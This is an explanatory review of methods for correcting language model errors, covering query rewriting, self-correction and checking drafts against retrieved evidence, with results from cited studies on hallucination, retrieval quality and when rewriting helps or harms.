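# Correcting language model errors before or after the answer: query rewriting, self-correction and checking against retrieved evidence

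## Where can an error in a language model's answer be corrected?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. After that its parameters stay fixed, and anything it can state without outside help has to come from them. Its answers are nearly always fluent, but some are wrong. A fluent statement that is false, or that the source supplied to the model does not support, is usually called a hallucination. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) trace the causes of hallucination to every stage of a model's development and use, from the choice of training text to the wording of a user's question, and conclude that no single remedy removes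 them all.

People who cannot retrain a language model can still try to correct its errors when a question is asked. Query rewriting is an input-side correction, meant to prevent errors by changing the wording or content of the question before it goes to the answering model or a search engine. Two other methods are output-side corrections, meant to repair errors in the model's first answer, the draft. In intrinsic self-correction, the model revises the draft without new outside information. Retrieval-augmented verification fetches documents after the draft exists, checks the draft's claims against them and corrects the claims that fail.

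### One question on its way to an answer

Natural Questions, a widely used test set of real search queries, contains the question "Who is the richest club in the championship?" When Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, put it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the reply was Leicester City. The test set's answer is Manchester City. In English football the Championship is the second tier, where Leicester City has played in recent years, while Manchester City plays in the tier above. So GPT-4o may have given a sensible answer to a question nobody meant to ask. A system with every optional step switched on would handle the query like this:

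1. The user types the question.
2. A rewriter, often the same language model with a different instruction, turns it into a fuller question that names the league, the season and the measure of wealth (optional).
3. A search engine finds relevant passages, say a ranking of clubs by revenue, and the system adds them to the question (optional).
4. The model writes a draft.
5. The model criticises its own draft, or the system looks up the draft's claims in documents fetched for that purpose (optional).
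6. The user receives the draft, a revised version of it, or a statement that the system cannot answer.

Each step depends on the output of the earlier ones. If the rewriter picks the wrong league, the search and the draft will use the wrong league too. A late check can repeat the same misreading. For example, a verifier that looks up the finances of second-tier clubs may well find good evidence for Leicester City. The rewriter runs before there is a draft to show whether the original wording would have caused a problem.

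Step 3 is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which is easy to confuse with verification because both use a search engine. An operator splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them in advance. When a question arrives, a component called the retriever picks the passages that match it best, and the model receives them with the question before it writes anything. RAG can greatly improve accuracy on facts that change. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, cites a test on 500 questions, many about recent events, in which adding search results raised GPT-4's strict accuracy by 47 percentage points. But the search may miss the right passage, the system may rely on a stale or unreliable one, or the model may fail to use a good passage in its prompt.

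RAG searches for evidence before the draft, using only the question. Verification searches after the draft, so it can also use the draft's names, dates and relationships to find documents that a search on the question alone would miss. These details can also mislead the search. Huang's review notes that a complete draft gives a new search more information to use but also introduces more unsupported assumptions. A system can use both methods, searching once before the draft and again after it.

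### Five causes of a wrong answer

Two wrong answers can look identical but have quite different causes, and the cause largely determines which step could have caught the error.

The richest-club question is an example of the simplest cause of error, a misread question. Huang and colleagues had a language model sort 3,824 questions from four test sets into those with one clear reading and those that need more context. It flagged 15.9% of the questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA and 53.4% of those from FRAMES, a set of multi-step questions, as needing more context. These shares are rough, since the classifier agreed with expert labels on only 77% of a small check set. The researchers then had a model rewrite the flagged questions into complete ones. GPT-4o's score for word overlap with the reference answer rose from 34.6% to 51.8% on the flagged questions from HotpotQA, another multi-step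 set. However, the rewriter could see the correct answers, so this result is an upper limit on what rewriting might achieve. Even with that advantage, scores fell in one of the eight comparisons, from 76.0% to 74.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the TriviaQA questions.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, ran the reverse experiment. They took 142 clear questions and removed the person or thing each one was about, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Across five open-weight models, the share of correct answers fell from 59.9% to 31.8%. For about a third of the stripped questions, the output was a request for the missing detail or a refusal, which is arguably the best response available. The models answered the rest as if nothing were missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might", so a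 later check triggered only by hedging in the draft will miss most of the errors.

In other cases the question is clear and the model has the fact stored but fails to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of a model that can complete a text about where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but cannot say which famous band first played there. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after seeing the article text leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had 95–98% of the facts stored by this measure, but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly, and 11–12% even when allowed to write out intermediate reasoning first. To count as recalling a fact, a model had to answer four versions of the question correctly, two of them asked in reverse,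 so the failure rate on any single question would be lower.

Calderon and colleagues also compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions of the same questions, and found no significant difference in performance. Reversing the direction of a question did affect performance, as did supplying the surrounding text. If this holds more widely, a rewrite that only paraphrases the question will seldom recover a lost fact, but one that adds context or reverses the question may help.

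Some errors involve facts the model never learned, or facts that have changed since its training ended. A birthday that appeared once, in a local obituary, may have left no usable trace in the model's parameters, and the name of a minister who took office last week cannot have left one. Rewording the question or asking the model to think again can correct these errors only by luck, so the fact has to come from a document.

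In a reasoning error, the question contains everything needed to answer it, but the model works it out incorrectly. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that answers 50 when asked for 5 + 5 × 5. The correct answer is 30, because multiplication comes before addition. A model could in principle catch such an error by checking its answer again without outside help, but experiments are needed to show whether models do.

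The last cause is a false premise in the question. In another of the survey's examples, a model is asked who was the first person to travel to Mars, and it names a "Sarah Collins" and gives the year as 2022. Nobody has travelled to Mars, so a good answer has to reject the premise. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) found that models that reason at length before answering still left 26–42% of false presuppositions unchallenged. Rewriting the query doesn't help if it corrects the grammar but keeps the false premise.

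### Why models guess

A model that lacks a fact may guess instead of admitting it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They attribute such errors to how models are trained and tested. Pretraining teaches a model what plausible text looks like, but when a fact follows no pattern, as with a birthday, every date is about equally plausible. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a well-calibrated model fresh from pretraining will err on such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests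 discourage this. When a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or "I don't know", guessing gives a better expected score, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, even though o4-mini was wrong more than three quarters of the time and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

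The proof applies to models before their later training, and the argument about tests is about incentives, so neither shows how much of today's error rate comes from guessing. But together they explain why a correction step cannot rely on the draft to include warnings where it is likely to be wrong.

### False, or only unsupported

So far, "wrong" has meant false, but a system that works with documents must also be judged on whether its answers are faithful to their source. Huang's review opens with the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office and a question about who holds it today. A model that copies the name from the passage is faithful to its source but gives a false answer, while one that supplies the current holder from its parameters gives a true answer that the passage does not support. If the user had asked who held the office according to the document, the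 older name would have been correct.

Researchers call agreement with the facts factuality and agreement with the source text faithfulness, and a correction can raise one while lowering the other. A verifier that relies on an outdated passage will replace the current office-holder's name with the predecessor's, which makes the answer better supported but wrong. An unsupported claim can also be true. In one of Alansari and Luqman's examples, the model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may well be accurate but is absent from the reference text. So when an experiment reports that checking made answers better supported, they may not have become more accurate.

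### Counting repairs and damage

Any step that replaces one answer with another can correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the step corrects, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong.

Take a set of questions and let the initial accuracy be the share answered correctly without the step. The wrong answers then make up 1 − initial accuracy of the set, and the step repairs a fraction of them equal to the recovery rate. The right answers make up the rest, and the step spoils a fraction of those equal to the harm rate. Swapping one wrong answer for another changes nothing. Subtracting the damage from the repairs gives the rule, which Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, states for self-correction:

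change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

Suppose a correction step fixes 20% of wrong answers but makes 5% of right answers wrong. On 2,000 questions, the results would be as follows.

| Initial accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | +7.5 points |
| 80% | 80 of 400 | 80 of 1,600 | 0 |
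| 95% | 20 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | −3.75 points |

The correction step is the same in every row, and only the model's initial accuracy increases. The step breaks even when initial accuracy equals the recovery rate divided by the sum of the recovery and harm rates, here 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%. If a model is already right 95% of the time, the recovery rate must be more than 19 times the harm rate for the step to improve accuracy. In one real case, Llama-3.1-70B revised its answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, and Zhang counted 122 repaired answers and 159 spoiled ones. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points even though the recovery rate (35.0%) was more than six times the harm rate (5.4%), because the model's initial accuracy of 89.3% was slightly above its break-even point of 86.5%.

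In practice, the rates will change as models improve. A strong model's remaining errors are probably harder to repair, but it may also be better at leaving a good answer alone. The table therefore doesn't predict how any particular system will perform, and a gain measured on a weak model is little guide to the gain on a strong one until someone measures both rates again.

The rule also applies to rewriting if the initial answer is taken to be the one the model would have given to the unaltered question. The data from Sadi and colleagues illustrate this if the full question is treated as a rewrite of the version with detail removed. In 469 cases a model answered both versions. Restoring the missing detail corrected 97 answers and made 20 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 16.4 percentage points. The published error rate implies that about 244 of the answers to the shortened questions were wrong,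 so the recovery rate was about 40% and the harm rate about 9%. The experimenters could restore the detail from the original question, but a rewriter in daily use has to infer it and will sometimes get it wrong.

A system that revises a draft answer has both versions and can keep the old one, but a system that rewrites the question normally never generates an answer to the original question. Errors introduced by rewriting can therefore be detected only by running the system with and without rewriting on questions with known answers. Even then, some of the differences are due to chance, because a model that samples its words at random can answer the same question differently on two runs.

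The rule also gives equal weight to correcting a wrong answer and spoiling a correct one, and it counts "I don't know" as a failure. Both choices can mislead. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. On SimpleQA, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would count only as harm under the rule. But when each wrong answer lost one point, the safeguard raised the model's average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

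## How does rewriting a question prevent errors, and when does it cause them?

A rewrite for an answering model has to state the task unambiguously, while a rewrite for a search engine has to closely match the wording of the documents that contain the answer. A rewrite can suit one use but not the other, and most experiments measure only one of them.

### Rewriting for the answering model

In 2023, GPT-4 sometimes got the question "Was Mother Teresa born on an even month?" wrong. It knew she was born in August but called August an odd month. In *Rephrase and Respond*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined the model's explanations and found that it sometimes took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days. August has 31, so the answer was correct on that reading. Few people asking the question would notice the second reading.

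One way to prevent errors is to have the model restate the question before answering it. In the one-step form, the user's question comes with an added instruction such as "Reword and elaborate on the inquiry, then provide an answer." The model restates the question and answers it in a single reply. Because it chooses each word based on all the text before it, the restatement influences the answer. In the two-step form, a rewriting model first receives the question with an instruction to rephrase and expand it while keeping all its information. A second call then gives the answering model both versions. The two models can be different, so a strong model can rewrite questions for a weak one.

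Deng and colleagues tested the one-step form on ten tasks, and GPT-4's average accuracy rose from 64.95% to 89.77%. About 94% of that gain came from six tasks. Three ask whether a famous person was born on an even day, month or year, two ask for the last letters of two or four names joined together, and one asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone. On the other four, which cover common sense, dates, sport and comparing ages, accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points.

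Part of the gain may come from the extra text a model writes when it restates a question, rather than from a clearer question. Writing more before answering can by itself help with step-by-step puzzles. In earlier work, a language model had already scored 100% on the two-name letter task when given examples that spelled out the intermediate steps. Many current models write out their reading of a question before answering, so a separate instruction to rephrase would probably help less now than it did in 2023.

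The birthday tasks show that wording can matter even when the model can already supply the fact. GPT-4 supplied the list of 105 celebrities and their birth dates itself, so missing knowledge explains few, if any, of its errors. Its scores on these yes-or-no questions rose from between 54% and 58%, barely above chance, to between 84% and 93% with rephrasing.

Rephrasing helped little in another of the tests. GPT-4 listed 105 four-character Chinese idioms, and the researchers then hid the first character of each and asked for it. Rephrasing raised the number of correct answers from 34 to 37. The question was already clear, and rephrasing it did not change the task, which was to recall the start of a phrase from its end. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that reversing a question affects recall while paraphrasing it does not.

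A model that rewrites a question for itself cannot add a fact it never learned. If it adds a guess to the question, the guess looks like something the user said. A stronger rewriter could pass on some knowledge, but the measured benefit is small. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, scored 3.6 to 5.0 points higher on five tasks with GPT-4's rewrites than with its own. Weaker models gained less than stronger ones from rephrasing questions themselves, and both GPT-3.5 and Vicuna lost a little accuracy on the sports questions.

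#### Removing text instead of adding it

Rephrase and Respond expands the question, whereas Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, cut text that could mislead the model. Language models learn from text in which names that appear once are likely to appear again, so a name in the prompt becomes more likely in the answer even when it is irrelevant. In one of their examples, the prompt remarks that Saratoga is a Californian city with many parks and then asks where Sam Liccardo, a mayor of San Jose, was born. Three models answered Saratoga, and they answered Sunnyvale when the remarks were about Sunnyvale instead.

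System 2 Attention calls the model twice, first with instructions to copy out the parts of the prompt that are relevant and free of the user's opinion, and to state the actual question separately. In the second call, the model receives only this cleaned version and a request to answer without bias. The name comes from psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thinking.

Weston and Sukhbaatar tested System 2 Attention, in which the model rewrites the prompt before answering it, using Llama-2-70B-chat on 200 TriviaQA prompts that also contained a remark from the user. One prompt asked which actor plays in the band Dogstar (Keanu Reeves) and added, "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure." Accuracy was 62.8% on these prompts and 82.0% when the researchers removed the remarks themselves. System 2 Attention reached 80.3%, recovering about nine-tenths of the loss.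 Asking the model to answer without bias, with no rewriting, reached 71.7%, achieving about half the improvement without a second model call. The rewrite also removes correct hints, and when the user's suggestion was right, the model did better on the unedited prompt.

Rewriting the questions raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% on 100 arithmetic problems, each with an added irrelevant sentence on the same topic. In a typical problem, the model answered that Mary had 328 sweets when the question included a sentence about Max's thousand extra books, and gave the correct answer of 25 when that sentence was removed. A third test asked for comments on arguments that the user claimed to like, dislike or have written, and a judge model scored the replies for neutral tone, not factual accuracy. The objectivity score rose by 71%, from 2.23 to 3.82 out of 5. The published summary gives the gain as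 57.4%, which matches the fall in the replies' average distance from neutral, from 2.77 to 1.18.

The two methods treat the original question differently. Two-step Rephrase and Respond keeps it next to the rewrite, so the answering model can ignore a bad rewrite. Weston and Sukhbaatar's method discards it. When they tried keeping the original prompt, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 74.5%, because the slanted remark could still influence the answer. But once the original is discarded, anything the first call wrongly cuts is lost, and they noticed that weaker models sometimes cut off the end of a long text, such as a poem, when copying it. So it makes sense to keep the original when the question is vague and to drop it when it contains something misleading.

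#### A small model that cleans up prompts

Both methods so far use a general model with a written instruction. Shim, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *CPR*, train a small model for the job, in a method they call Curative Prompt Refinement. Their training data has three parts: 10,000 Wikipedia passages paired with copies containing punctuation errors, 2,114 badly worded questions paired with better versions, and 10,000 keywords from the database Wikidata paired with short descriptions. The trained model then handles a prompt as follows:

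1. It corrects the grammar and rewords unclear phrases.
2. It writes several short descriptions of what the prompt is about.
3. The system ranks the descriptions by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, and adds the least surprising ones to the prompt.
4. The answering model receives the result.

The test used 8,000 badly formed search queries from a Google collection. A GPT-3 judge gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 (fully accurate) to 1 (wholly invented). When a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 rewrote the queries, the average score fell from 0.51 to 0.13 if Llama-2 also wrote the answers, and from 0.16 to 0.04 if GPT-3.5 did. The judge rated the answers to the rewritten queries better than the answers to the originals in 92% of comparisons for Llama-2 and 96% for GPT-3.5.

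In both cases, correcting and rewording the prompt gave half of the reduction and the added descriptions gave the other half. The second half is harder to trust because the descriptions come from a small model's memory, and perplexity measures how predictable a sentence is, not whether it is true. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" may well score better than a true statement about an obscure town. The judge was an older language model, and Shim and colleagues did not check its verdicts against reference answers. Their results table also gives two of the rewriters win rates of zero and perfect hallucination scores, which look like unfilled cells. The direction of the effect is plausible, since garbled prompts are easy to misread, but measuring its size requires a test with known answers.

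### Rewriting for a search engine

Search engines match queries to passages in two main ways. BM25, a standard formula from the 1990s, scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and every passage into lists of numbers, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's, so it can match "car" with "automobile", which BM25 cannot. With either method, a rewrite helps only if it moves the query closer to the passages that hold the answer.

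In 2023, Ma and colleagues put a trained rewriter in front of an ordinary RAG system, a design they called Rewrite-Retrieve-Read. There was no set of ideal search queries to train the rewriter on, so they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The rewriter writes a query, the search engine and answering model use it to produce an answer, and the reward depends on how well that answer matches the reference answer. Only the rewriter changes during training. In their review, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) credit this work with showing that a complex question is often a poor search query, and that rewriting helps most where questions and evidence are least alike.

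Rewarding a rewritten query based on the final answer measures what the user cares about, but it can misjudge the query itself. A useless query gets full reward if the answering model already had the fact in its parameters, and a good query gets none if the model misreads a good passage.

HyDE, which Gao and colleagues proposed in the same year, does not require training the rewriter. A language model writes a made-up passage that answers the question, and a dense retriever looks for real passages similar to it. The rationale, according to Tang and colleagues, is that a document looks more like an answer than like a question. The made-up passage does not have to be correct. If the question is who first climbed a certain mountain and the model names the wrong climber and year, the passage will still contain the mountain's name and the vocabulary of mountaineering history, so the retriever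 may find the right page. But it may also retrieve pages about the wrong climber.

Zhao, Yu and Xu (2025), in *Beyond the limitation of a single query*, trained small models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to search in rounds, writing several versions of the query in each round. The search engine runs all the versions, and a second language model, which does not change during training, condenses the results into a short summary. The small model then either searches again or answers. The reward is one point for an answer that exactly matches the reference, plus 0.2 for following the required format. The trained models' variants either reword the query, as when "where did he die" becomes "location of death", or widen it, as when "Alex's father" becomes "Alex's family".

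Across seven sets of questions, the system's average share of exactly correct answers was 44.6%, compared with 33.2% for Search-R1, an earlier system that sends one query at a time. Both systems received the same number of passages. Asking for more queries was not enough, since Search-R1 still averaged 33.0% when Zhao and colleagues instructed it to write several queries and gave it the summarising model without new training. When they removed the summarising model and trained only the query expansion, the average was 36.4%, so expansion by itself accounts for less than a third of the improvement. The summarising model was also larger than the small models it served, and replacing it with an 8-billion-parameter version lowered the best 3-billion-parameter system's score from 45.7% to 38.9%.

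### When rewriting makes the search worse

Studies of harm mostly measure the search results and not the final answers. The usual measure is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Each result gets a relevance grade, usually 1 for a relevant passage and 0 for any other, and a relevant passage counts for less the lower it appears:

DCG@10 = sum over ranks i = 1 to 10 of (relevance at rank i) / log₂(i + 1)

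nDCG@10 is DCG@10 divided by the highest DCG@10 that any ordering could achieve, so it runs from 0 to 1. If a question has only one relevant passage, the score is 1 when that passage is ranked first, 0.63 when it is second, 0.5 when it is third, and 0 when it is not in the first ten.

In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, Kotte (2026) tested rewriting every query with one fixed instruction, a common arrangement in commercial products. A small model, Ministral 8B, was instructed to make each query clearer and add relevant context while preserving its intent. Averaged over four dense-retriever set-ups, nDCG@10 fell by 9.0% on FiQA (648 questions about finance), rose by 5.1% on TREC-COVID (50 queries about the pandemic) and barely changed on SciFact (300 scientific claims). The fall on FiQA appeared in all four set-ups and also with GPT-4o-mini as the rewriter. The rise on TREC-COVID is much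 less certain, because the query set is small and one of the four set-ups showed a slight fall.

According to Kotte, rewriting a question replaces some of its words, and the effect depends on whether the documents use the new words. One FiQA user asked whether it was possible to "transfer" stock into a retirement account. The rewriter changed this to "rollover", but the relevant document used only "transfer", and the score dropped from 1 to 0. On TREC-COVID, a rewrite that replaced "2019-nCOV" with "COVID-19", the name most of the documents use, raised the score from 0.32 to 0.87. About 96% of the FiQA rewrites replaced at least one word, whether they helped or hurt, so the presence of a replacement does not predict whether a rewrite will help.

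The examples are persuasive, but the overall statistics only partly support the explanation. On FiQA, the share of query words that also appear in the relevant documents fell only from 56.4% to 55.0%, while search quality dropped 9%. On TREC-COVID, rewriting moved 83% of the 12 queries that got worse towards words that are more common in the collection, compared with 71% of the 24 that improved. These groups are small, but the results suggest that using more common words is not enough to make a query worse. Some rewrites fail for other reasons, for example by narrowing a general question about a tax form to one variant of the form.

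To rewrite queries only when it helps, Kotte built a gate, a rule that decides for each query whether to use the rewrite. The gate had information that a real system would lack, including how many query words appeared in the relevant documents. Even so, given one harmful and one harmless rewrite from FiQA, it would rank them correctly only about 59% of the time. The FiQA score was 0.499 with the gate and 0.500 without any rewriting.

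Even a perfect gate, which always chose the better of the original query and the rewrite, would have raised nDCG@10 only from 0.500 to 0.530 on FiQA and from 0.656 to 0.689 on SciFact. Kotte describes this as a ceiling of 3 points. The gain would have been larger on TREC-COVID, where the perfect choice would have scored 0.594, 8 points above never rewriting and 3.5 above always rewriting. The 3-point ceiling also applies only to choosing between the original and one rewrite. A system that picks from several kinds of rewrite, as QueryBandits does, has more good options. Telling the rewriter to leave technical terms, names and numbers alone also helped, cutting the share of FiQA queries that got worse from 35.3% to 23.6%, while inviting it to expand freely raised the share to 42.4%.

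#### Unfamiliar and ambiguous queries

HyDE and similar methods have a model write about a subject it may know nothing about. In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They first had the rewriting model answer each question and treated the question as familiar if the answer was right. They then compared three kinds of rewrite: a made-up answer, a list of related keywords, and a plain paraphrase.

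On MS MARCO, a large set of web search questions, made-up answers written by Llama-3-8B raised BM25's nDCG@10 by 4.0 points (on a scale of 0 to 100) for familiar questions and lowered it by 1.1 for unfamiliar ones. Paraphrases raised it by 1.8 points for familiar questions and left it unchanged for unfamiliar ones. This makes sense because a paraphrase needs no knowledge of the answer, while a made-up answer often contains a wrong name that BM25 weights heavily. With Contriever, a dense retriever, every kind of rewrite lowered the score on MS MARCO, and made-up answers lowered it by 8.2 points for familiar questions and 14.1 for unfamiliar ones. The paper's title is too sweeping, however, because on Natural Questions made-up answers improved BM25 by 7.4 points even when the model could not answer the question.

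To test ambiguous queries, Abe and colleagues used AmbigDocs, a set of questions about names that several people, places or things share. They measured recall, the share of relevant documents found among the first 100 results. With Contriever and made-up answers, recall fell from 88.7% to 71.7% for names with two or three meanings, and from 72.8% to 47.3% for names with four or more. Expansion helped less for meanings whose Wikipedia pages receive fewer visits. A rewriter tends to write about the best-known bearer of a name, which worsens results for users who meant a different one. Paraphrasing with BM25 avoided this problem and improved results for both popular and less popular meanings. With E5, another dense retriever, paraphrasing reduced recall for the most ambiguous names from 70.1% to 32.5%.

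#### Strong search engines gain least

Some of these differences depend on how good the search engine already is. Killingback and Zamani (2025), in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks*, compared nine retrievers on eight difficult tasks, using the original queries and three kinds of rewrite by Google's Gemma-3 27B: a direct answer, an invented document, and the model's full reasoning followed by a draft answer. The table gives nDCG@10 for BM25 and GTE Qwen 7B, the strongest retriever in the comparison.

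| Retriever and task | Original query | Direct answer | Invented document | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, average of eight tasks | 0.128 | 0.172 | 0.195 | 0.180 |
| GTE Qwen 7B, average of eight tasks | 0.346 | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.289 |
| BM25, finding theorems | 0.021 | 0.315 | 0.308 | 0.291 |
| GTE Qwen 7B, finding theorems | 0.374 | 0.427 | 0.367 | 0.404 |
| BM25, half-remembered films | 0.011 | 0.045 | 0.051 | 0.023 |
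| GTE Qwen 7B, half-remembered films | 0.253 | 0.114 | 0.084 | 0.160 |

On average, every kind of rewrite helped BM25 and harmed GTE Qwen. Killingback and Zamani suggest that a strong retriever can already match a question to the right topic, so rewriting mostly adds unnecessary or incorrect text. The rewritten query may also be less similar to those the retriever was trained on.

The effect of rewriting depends on the task as well as the strength of the retriever. In the theorem task, the query is a maths problem and the target is a theorem that would help to solve it. The two share few words, but a worked answer is likely to name the theorem. Two of the three rewrites helped even GTE Qwen here, and this task alone produced most of BM25's average gain from direct answers. In the film task, people describe a film whose title they have forgotten. A direct answer has to guess the title, and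 a wrong guess leads the retriever to search for the wrong film, which probably explains why GTE Qwen lost more than half of its score.

The table also suggests that an operator with a weak search engine would gain far more from a better retriever than from a rewriter. BM25 with the best of the three rewrites scored 0.195 on average, well below the 0.346 that GTE Qwen scored with no rewriting.

### A wrong guess, and asking the user instead

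One of Kotte's FiQA examples shows how a rewrite can resolve an ambiguity incorrectly. The user asked, "How does 'taking over payments' work?" In personal finance, this usually means that a buyer takes over someone else's remaining loan payments, for instance on a car. The original query retrieved relevant passages and scored 0.83. The rewriter was given only the query and an instruction to add context. It produced a question about taking over payments "in e-commerce platforms", and none of the relevant passages appeared in the first ten results.

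The experiment stopped after the search. In a full system, the answering model would probably receive passages about online shops and write a fluent explanation of how they process payments. A later check could repeat the misreading, as with the richest-club question.

The system could instead have asked whether the user meant taking on another person's loan or handling payments in an online shop. The user knows the answer, so a short reply would settle the matter. The price is an extra exchange. Let q be the probability that the rewriter picks the intended meaning, L the cost to the user of an answer to the wrong question, and c the cost of one extra exchange. Asking is the better choice when

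(1 − q) × L > c

Suppose the rewriter guesses what an ambiguous question means correctly 70% of the time. Over 100 such questions, guessing gives 30 users an answer to the wrong question, while asking users what they meant adds 100 exchanges. Asking is worthwhile if a wrong answer is worse for the user than about 3.3 extra exchanges. If the system also asks about 100 clear questions, it adds 200 exchanges to prevent the same 30 errors, and the threshold doubles to about 6.7. A system is likely to ask about clear questions by mistake, since the classifier that Huang and colleagues used to detect unclear questions often disagreed with experts.

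The harm from a wrong answer depends mainly on whether the user notices the mistake. Someone who asks about a car loan and gets an answer about online shops will notice at once and rephrase, which takes little more effort than answering a clarifying question. But someone who asks about a drug's side effects and gets an accurate list for a drug with a similar name may not notice. Showing the user the rewritten question is an easy compromise, because it makes a wrong guess visible without delaying the answer. One-step Rephrase and Respond does this automatically if the system displays the whole reply.

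A system can also avoid choosing one interpretation by searching with both the original query and the rewrite, or by answering each plausible meaning in turn. Searching with both would have let the system still find the good passages in the payments example. Answering each meaning works well when there are two but not when there are ten. Some ambiguities can be handled without guessing or asking the user. For example, if the answer depends on the date, the model can give the current answer and say when it applies.

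Asking the user to clarify helps only when the user has the missing information. The person who wanted to "transfer" stock had a clear question and could not have known which word the documents used. Asking what they meant would have delayed them, and the search would have worked if the system had kept their wording.

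## Can a system learn which rewrite a question needs?

Kotte's gate decided only whether to use a particular rewrite, and it did no better than leaving every query alone. A more ambitious system would choose among several kinds of rewrite for each question, such as expanding or simplifying it. Working towards this, a team at J.P. Morgan AI Research first trained a small model to predict which questions a language model will get wrong. It then built QueryBandits, which learns by trial and error which rewrite suits which question. The team reports large gains for QueryBandits, but its tables suggest that a bonus in the scoring accounts for all of the average gain.

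### Predicting errors from the question alone

HalluciBot, the earlier system, reads a question and estimates the risk of a wrong answer before any model has answered it. Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2025), in *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?*, created its training data as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 rewrites a question in five very different ways, with the meaning unchanged.
2. Six separate calls to GPT-3.5 answer the original and the five rewordings, one each.
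3. A program compares each answer with the reference answer.
4. If any of the six answers is wrong, the question counts as risky.

They repeated this for 369,837 questions from 13 test sets. Some questions came with answer choices, some with a passage containing the answer, and some with neither. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that takes little compute to run, to predict the label from the question's text.

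HalluciBot labelled 69.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with about 59% for a program that called every question risky. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged questions that are risky with the share of risky questions that are flagged, was 76.0%, against 74.4% for flagging every question. The wording of a question evidently carries some information about risk, though not much that this classifier could use.

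The simulation that produced the labels is more informative. Watson and colleagues also ran a version of it in which GPT-3.5 answered the original question six times without rewording.

| How GPT-3.5 was asked | All six right | Some right | None right | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question six times | 56.4% | 21.9% | 21.7% | 67.9% |
| Original and five rewordings | 44.3% | 35.1% | 20.6% | 63.9% |

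GPT-3.5 gave a mixture of right and wrong answers to 35.1% of the questions when the wording varied, and to 21.9% when it stayed the same. The researchers had set the model to choose its words with a good deal of randomness, so more than half of its apparent sensitivity to wording could be chance. Arbitrary rewording seldom produced a right answer that repeating the question would have missed. It raised the share of questions with at least one right answer only from 78.3% to 79.4%, and it lowered average accuracy by four points.

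Watson and colleagues then used HalluciBot to guide rewriting. GPT-3.5 wrote several versions of each risky question, and HalluciBot picked the one with the lowest predicted risk. The best-known result is 95.7% accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but a question counted as correct if any of up to five generated answers was right. A chatbot user gets one answer, so this score does not measure how often that answer would be right. Unguided rewriting of the same risky questions scored 92.9% under the same rule, so the guidance added 2.8 points. One guided variant did worse than unguided rewriting, at 90.2%.

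Guided rewriting with HalluciBot also moved about half of the risky questions into the safe class. HalluciBot both chose the rewrites and classified them, so this result shows that rewriting can change the classification, but not whether it improved the answers.

### Features that go with wrong answers

HalluciBot gives a risk but no reason for it. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for reasons in *What Makes a Good Query?* by having a language model tag the same 369,837 questions with 17 yes-or-no features. These include pronouns with no clear referent, negation, rare words, superlatives, words with several meanings, unstated assumptions and a clear purpose. GPT-4o answered six rewordings of each question, and the researchers called a question safe if no answer was wrong, borderline if one to three were, and risky if four or more were.

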